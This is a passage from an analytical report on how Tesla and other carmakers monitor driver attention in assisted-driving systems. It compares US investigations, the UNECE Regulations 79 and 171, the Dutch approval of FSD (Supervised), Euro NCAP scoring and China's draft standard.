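Researchers could also use the change to compare crashes per mile for Model 3 cars sold in the US shortly before and after January 2026. Counting all driving, regardless of which functions were on, would avoid the bias from drivers choosing easier miles for Autopilot. Australia could serve as a check on other trends, because Tesla's *Autopilot* page for customers there still lists Autosteer as a feature. But the comparison would mix the effects of losing Autosteer and gaining FSD, and researchers would need to know which cars had FSD subscriptions to separate them.

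### From the steering wheel to the camera

Tesla changed how it checks drivers as FSD took over more of the driving. It began monitoring them with the cabin camera in 2021, but Electrek's *Tesla starts monitoring drivers for yawns and eye blinking* (2023) reports that steering torque was still the main check two years later. By then, Tesla was also starting to count yawns and blinks to estimate drowsiness.

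In 2024 Tesla made the cabin camera its main way of monitoring drivers, according to release notes for software version 2024.9.5 quoted by Notebookcheck. Musk had dismissed this kind of technology as ineffective in 2018. The camera addresses the NTSB's main criticism of torque sensing.

The first version of Tesla's attention monitoring system gave a warning whenever the driver wore sunglasses. Tesla added support for sunglasses in September 2024, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices*. That made the system less annoying, but dark lenses can hide the driver's eyes from the camera. The camera also looks for phones and other handheld devices.

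Tesla's written rules in 2024 still required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and forbade them to use handheld devices, according to release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*.

Tesla's rule about keeping hands on the wheel has since become less consistent. In April 2025, the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of the Model S manual told drivers they "must keep" their hands on the wheel. In one 2026 version of the page, Tesla instead tells them to remain attentive and be ready to take over. The version for older cars still requires hands on the wheel.

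Tesla improved its monitoring while relaxing its hands-on-wheel requirements, so the camera's effect is as hard to isolate as it is with Super Cruise and BlueCruise.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the camera monitoring may fail to detect an inattentive driver and that "the absence of a warning does not mean it is safe" to stop paying attention. This is sound advice, but a driver who has looked away many times without a warning has learned from experience to assume that it is safe.

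### Phones, and the case for fewer warnings

In December 2025, Musk told an X user that drivers could text while using the latest version of FSD, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and a person using FSD still counts as the driver.

In January, after Tesla dropped Autosteer, Musk wrote that the "massive value jump" would come when people could be on their phones or asleep for the whole ride. He was describing a future, unsupervised version, but subscribers were paying for one they still had to supervise.

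Musk argues for fewer warnings on the grounds that strict monitoring can backfire. He says drivers who want to read a message switch FSD off, steer with a knee while they look at the phone, and then switch it back on. In his view, if they are going to look anyway, they would be safer with the car driving.

Whether this is right depends on how much more drivers would use their phones if the car let them. Suppose a minute on the phone is five times as dangerous when steering by hand as with FSD on. Looser monitoring then lowers the risk if drivers only shift their existing phone use to times when FSD is on, but raises it if they spend more than five times as long on the phone. In Virginia Tech's study of owners, the odds of a visual or manual side task were 80% higher with both functions on. That is far short of a fivefold increase, but no carmaker's chief executive had told those drivers that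 texting was sometimes acceptable.

Tesla's second argument is that a car that drives well enough doesn't need a very attentive supervisor. On its Australian page, Tesla says cars using FSD and active safety features have fewer collisions than cars driven without them, though researchers dispute its statistics.

The logic is sound, since a car that rarely needs its driver to intervene can be safe even if the driver is less alert. But Tesla would have to show that FSD has improved enough to offset drivers' reduced attention on the streets where they now use it, and Tesla has not published how often drivers have to prevent a crash.

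### Sleeping drivers and the federal investigations

On 10 September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, about Tesla drivers who seemed to be asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the letter cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026. Krishnamoorthi urged NHTSA to ensure that carmakers guard against foreseeable misuse. He also asked whether the agency had tested Tesla's monitoring with the camera covered, in poor visibility, or with drivers who used hats or sunglasses to interfere with it.

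*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) contrasts these questions with Europe's approval of FSD. The reports have continued, and *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes dozens of incidents in the US and Canada.

Forty-three videos can't show how common this is. Tesla has well over a million FSD subscribers, some people may have pretended to sleep, and most real cases never appear on video. A clip of a few seconds also doesn't show whether the car was about to warn the driver. Comparing this with ordinary driving is also difficult, because people who fall asleep while steering by hand soon leave the lane, so passersby have little time to film them. Some of the people in these videos may have been saved because their Tesla kept driving.

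Still, a driver who is really asleep cannot respond to a hazard, and a camera that measures blinks should detect closed eyes. If even a few of the videos show drivers sleeping for minutes at a time, the monitoring has failed at what should be one of its easier tasks.

NHTSA's two open investigations into FSD deal mainly with the car's mistakes, which are more dangerous if drivers aren't watching. The agency opened one of them in October 2025, covering 2.9 million cars, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. It said FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". A driver may have only a second or two to stop the car from entering a junction illegally, and one who is reading a message would probably look up too late.

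In March 2026 NHTSA escalated the other investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars. The agency is concerned that FSD may not detect problems in poor visibility or warn the driver about them. If it doesn't, the driver has to notice without help that visibility is too poor for the cameras. A driver who relies on the car's warnings is unlikely to notice this, even if the cabin camera works perfectly.

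## European and Chinese rules for combined systems

Tesla could send Autosteer to American cars in October 2015 without a regulator's approval. As the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains, US carmakers certify their own cars and the government checks them once they are on the road. In the European Union, a carmaker must first get approval from a national authority such as RDW. European regulators can therefore require driver monitoring as a condition of sale, without having to show that its absence caused crashes.

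The EU applies vehicle regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The two main UNECE regulations on automatic steering let carmakers combine lane centering with adaptive cruise control, but set conditions on how the car steers and monitors the driver.

### Regulation 79 and the reduced Autopilot of 2019

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment. The version in force in 2019 required a car with lane centering to show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel and to add a sound within 30 seconds. If the driver still didn't take the wheel, lane centering had to switch off within another 30 seconds. Version 8.0 of Tesla's software had waited two or three minutes at highway speeds before its first warning.

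The regulation also limited the sideways acceleration that lane centering could produce in a bend to 3 m/s². That acceleration equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend, so at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s):

smallest radius = 27.8² ÷ 3 ≈ 257 metres

On a tighter bend, the car had to slow down or the driver had to help steer. The car could change lanes automatically only on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver had to start each lane change, and the car had to begin moving across within five seconds.

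In May 2019 Tesla sent European owners an update to comply with these rules. The update limited how far Autosteer could turn the wheel, which made Autosteer less able to follow bends, and canceled lane changes that the car could not begin in time. American owners kept the less restricted version.

The cornering limit might have helped keep drivers attentive, because people who often have to step in have a reason to keep watching. But it could also surprise a driver who had already stopped watching. The hands-on rule had the same basic weakness as Autopilot's own check, because it did not cover where the driver was looking.

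### Eyes as well as hands

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* took effect in September 2024. It covers combined systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems", and allows features that Regulation 79 did not, but it requires carmakers to monitor the driver's eyes as well as their hands.

The regulation defines "driver disengagement" as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. In practice, the car treats drivers as disengaged if their hands are off the wheel, or if their eyes or head point away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The carmaker specifies those areas, which can't include the dashboard or instrument panel.

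Above 10 km/h, the car must respond within set times. Adding up the intervals gives the following limits, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

| Latest response | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
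| Instruction to take over | 13 seconds | None specified |
| Car begins to stop itself | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres before the first warning to look at the road is due and 650 metres before it must begin to stop. The sequence can end a long lapse in attention, but it can't protect a driver who looks away just before a hazard appears.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane on a highway when that is possible and safe. This partly addresses the objection Christopher Hart raised after the Williston crash to a system whose last resort was to stop in its lane. The carmaker must also lock persistently inattentive drivers out of the system until they next start the car, but the regulation requires this only after a second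 emergency stop. IIHS wants a lockout after the first.

### The duty to prevent overreliance

Carmakers must have strategies to "avoid driver overreliance" and guard against foreseeable misuse. The regulation's introduction gives the reason: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it to work every time. This is the critics' argument, which UNECE used to justify monitoring drivers rather than separating the two functions. Carmakers also must not mislead customers about what a system can do.

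Under Regulation 171, a glance at the road can count as renewed attention after 0.2 seconds, the same threshold that let the BlueCruise driver in the San Antonio crash keep looking at his screen. The regulation requires carmakers to address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road or warning the driver immediately. But it gives no figures, so the protection depends on what the approval authority accepts. It also acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect mental distraction.

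The rules also leave room for mode confusion. When a driver switches off the combined system, the car must not automatically fall back to cruise control. But turning the wheel counts as a temporary override of the steering alone, so the car could still hold its speed, as Teslas did in the 111 crashes that NHTSA linked to this problem. Pressing the accelerator likewise overrides only the speed control, as it did at Key Largo. The rules include a general requirement that carmakers design against mode confusion, and they forbid the combined system from suppressing emergency braking.

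The regulation's scope may matter more than any of these details. As published in 2024, it does not apply to automatic steering approved under Regulation 79, even if the car also controls its speed, unless the carmaker declares the steering part of the newer kind of system. A carmaker could therefore sell basic lane centering with cruise control under the older hands-on rule. UNECE required eye monitoring for more capable automation, which fits NHTSA's view that the strength of the checks should match the capability of the system.

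### The Dutch approval of FSD (Supervised)

The original Regulation 171 did not cover hands-off driving or maneuvers that the car starts without the driver's confirmation. FSD (Supervised) did not fully comply, so Tesla used an exemption in Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. According to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a system qualifies for an exemption if it offers an equivalent level of safety. RDW granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It was valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could choose to recognize it.

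RDW said it had examined the system for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads. Drivers don't have to hold the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. The system warns inattentive drivers and can eventually lock them out temporarily. RDW said that reading a newspaper while driving was therefore neither permitted nor possible.

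In April RDW claimed that strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After the Dutch infrastructure minister had to explain the approval to parliament in June, RDW claimed only that it was at least as safe. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it used data from recent Teslas without FSD and data it had collected itself. Recent Teslas are a much better comparison than the average car on the road, which Tesla uses in its marketing. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the result comes from the monitoring and how much from better driving by the car.

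RDW also stressed that the European software differs from the American version, so the two are not directly comparable. This difference equally weakens the argument that American crashes justify rejecting FSD in Europe and any claim by Tesla that its billions of American miles prove the European version is safe.

The approval requires Tesla to report safety-critical incidents and to send RDW performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026). RDW now receives monthly reports and had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident by late November (TecStudio, *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla*, 2026). That is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate without the number of incidents and the miles driven.

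### The objection on overreliance

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW a list of questions six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC argues that the system appears to go beyond even the looser rules that UNECE was preparing. In a later letter to national ministers, ETSC asked how anyone had shown that overreliance was under control "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track".

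The field trials suggest this is the right question. In Virginia Tech's research, distraction rose with automation among owners but not among people who had borrowed a car for four weeks. RDW's staff drove the Tesla for much longer, but they were assessing it, so their experience is weak evidence of how a commuter will behave in the sixth month of use.

ETSC asked other countries to wait for safety evidence from Dutch roads (Connected Automated Driving, *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*, 2026). Crash counts would take a long time to provide this evidence because serious crashes are rare and the Dutch fleet is small. Monthly records of how often the car warns each driver could show much sooner whether drivers are becoming less attentive.

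ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* also points out that Europe lacks an independent investigator like the NTSB. Several European countries allow hands-off driving with BlueCruise, yet the best evidence of how its monitoring can fail came from the NTSB's investigations in Texas and Pennsylvania. ETSC's videos of Teslas crossing solid lines in the Netherlands are less relevant to overreliance because they show mistakes by the car, though an attentive driver would need to catch those mistakes.

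If the EU authorizes the exemption, Article 40 of the same law requires the European Commission to start changing the general rules, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Just Auto reports that this is likely to take about two years, after which other carmakers could use the technology too. ETSC objects that national officials would make this decision in private.

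In January 2026, UNECE delegates endorsed rules for maneuvers that the car starts by itself, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere (ETSC, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, 2026). A proposal in April 2026 would let cars operate without hands-on warnings at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Tesla Assisted Driving and the EU vote

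Germany objected mainly to FSD's name and to a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. After talks with Tesla, the German transport ministry said on 6 October that it would support EU-wide approval with the excess capped at 10% (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but still sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the US (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

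*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the new limit on 3 November. The setting also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, which brings it closer to Regulation 171's ban on default settings above the speed limit. The lower limit makes each lapse in attention less dangerous even if drivers are no more attentive. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, a driver who looks away for five seconds now covers at most 122 metres instead of 167.

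*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that RDW saw no need to amend the original approval, because the changes did not affect how the system worked.

Later in November, RDW approved restrictions that deal more directly with the driver. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Few European roads outside Germany allow such speeds, so the rule will seldom apply. Jakobi also mentions earlier attention warnings, which should affect many more trips.

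The EU had not voted on approval by 5 December 2026. The agenda of its Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles lists a possible vote for 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also describes the vote as uncertain. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi counts twelve countries that have recognized the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. Germany, whose support would add nearly a fifth of the EU's population, is not among them.

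The Commission has said that all parties still think technical changes are needed to resolve safety concerns. If the committee rejects the proposal, the national approvals will expire after six months.

### Euro NCAP's arithmetic

Euro NCAP cannot keep a car off the market, but its ratings influence buyers. In 2020 it began grading combined systems with a formula that reflected the argument about overreliance. It gave each car three scores out of 100, for how well the car assisted the driver, kept the driver engaged, and coped in an emergency. The total was the third score plus the lower of the first two.

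The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for driver engagement and 95 for safety backup. The total adds the safety backup score to the lower of the other two, so the car received 36 + 95 = 131, a grade of "Moderate". Improving Autosteer would not have raised that total. If the car's engagement score had matched its assistance score, the total would have been 182, above the 174 of the top-rated car, a Mercedes GLE.

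More than three years before the US recall, Euro NCAP had identified much the same mismatch that NHTSA later described. The European car already had to meet the hands-on limits of Regulation 79, but these were not enough to earn it a good engagement score.

In June 2025 Euro NCAP gave its top grade to the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X for balancing driver engagement with safety backup. It added in the full title of its announcement, *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), that Tesla and Volvo "could do better". Like the insurers' safeguard ratings in the US, these grades assess the car's design and can't show how its owners behave.

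### China's standard after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi, the car was driving at 116 km/h with its combined system on as it approached roadworks that closed its lane. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h within a few seconds of the warning.

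Xiaomi's records also show a distraction warning, then a hands-off warning about eight minutes before the crash. These warnings suggest that the driver had been inattentive earlier in the trip, but they don't show what the driver was doing at the end. The driver did react to the final alert, so the crash also suggests that the system recognized the roadworks too late. Better driver monitoring would solve that problem only if the driver was looking ahead and could see the closure sooner.

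The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance". Under the draft, the car would have to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, give escalating warnings, and restrict the system if the driver did not respond. The ministry proposed a start date of 1 January 2027 for newly approved models.

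The Chinese draft covers both simple lane centering with cruise control and systems that follow a navigation route. This makes it broader than the 2024 text of Regulation 171, which gave basic systems a way to avoid eye monitoring. Like the European rules, it allows driver-assistance features to be combined and requires the car to monitor the driver.

### Acting before or after the crashes

The American approach took longer to change the car, with more than seven years passing between the Williston crash and the recall. Even then, the recall set no fixed limit on how long a driver could look away. By 2019, European rules already required cars to warn drivers within 15 seconds after they let go of the wheel.

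Approval before sale also gives regulators control over later changes. RDW had to assess the new speed limit and the new name before Tesla could put them in European cars. In the US, by contrast, Tesla adjusted one of its recall fixes after releasing it, and NHTSA had to ask about the change. However, the European process delays new features, so if FSD makes driving safer, Europeans waited years for that benefit.

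The American system has produced better evidence about overreliance, because NHTSA can examine hundreds of reported crashes and the NTSB can recover where a driver was looking. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to monitor their systems in use, but it defines a safety-critical event more narrowly than the US reporting order. It counts a collision only if the system was on at the time and the collision either injured someone badly enough to need medical help or set off an airbag or similar device. If a European driver notices a hazard late, switches the system off and crashes two seconds later, the crash might not be counted, but it would fall within NHTSA's 30-second window.
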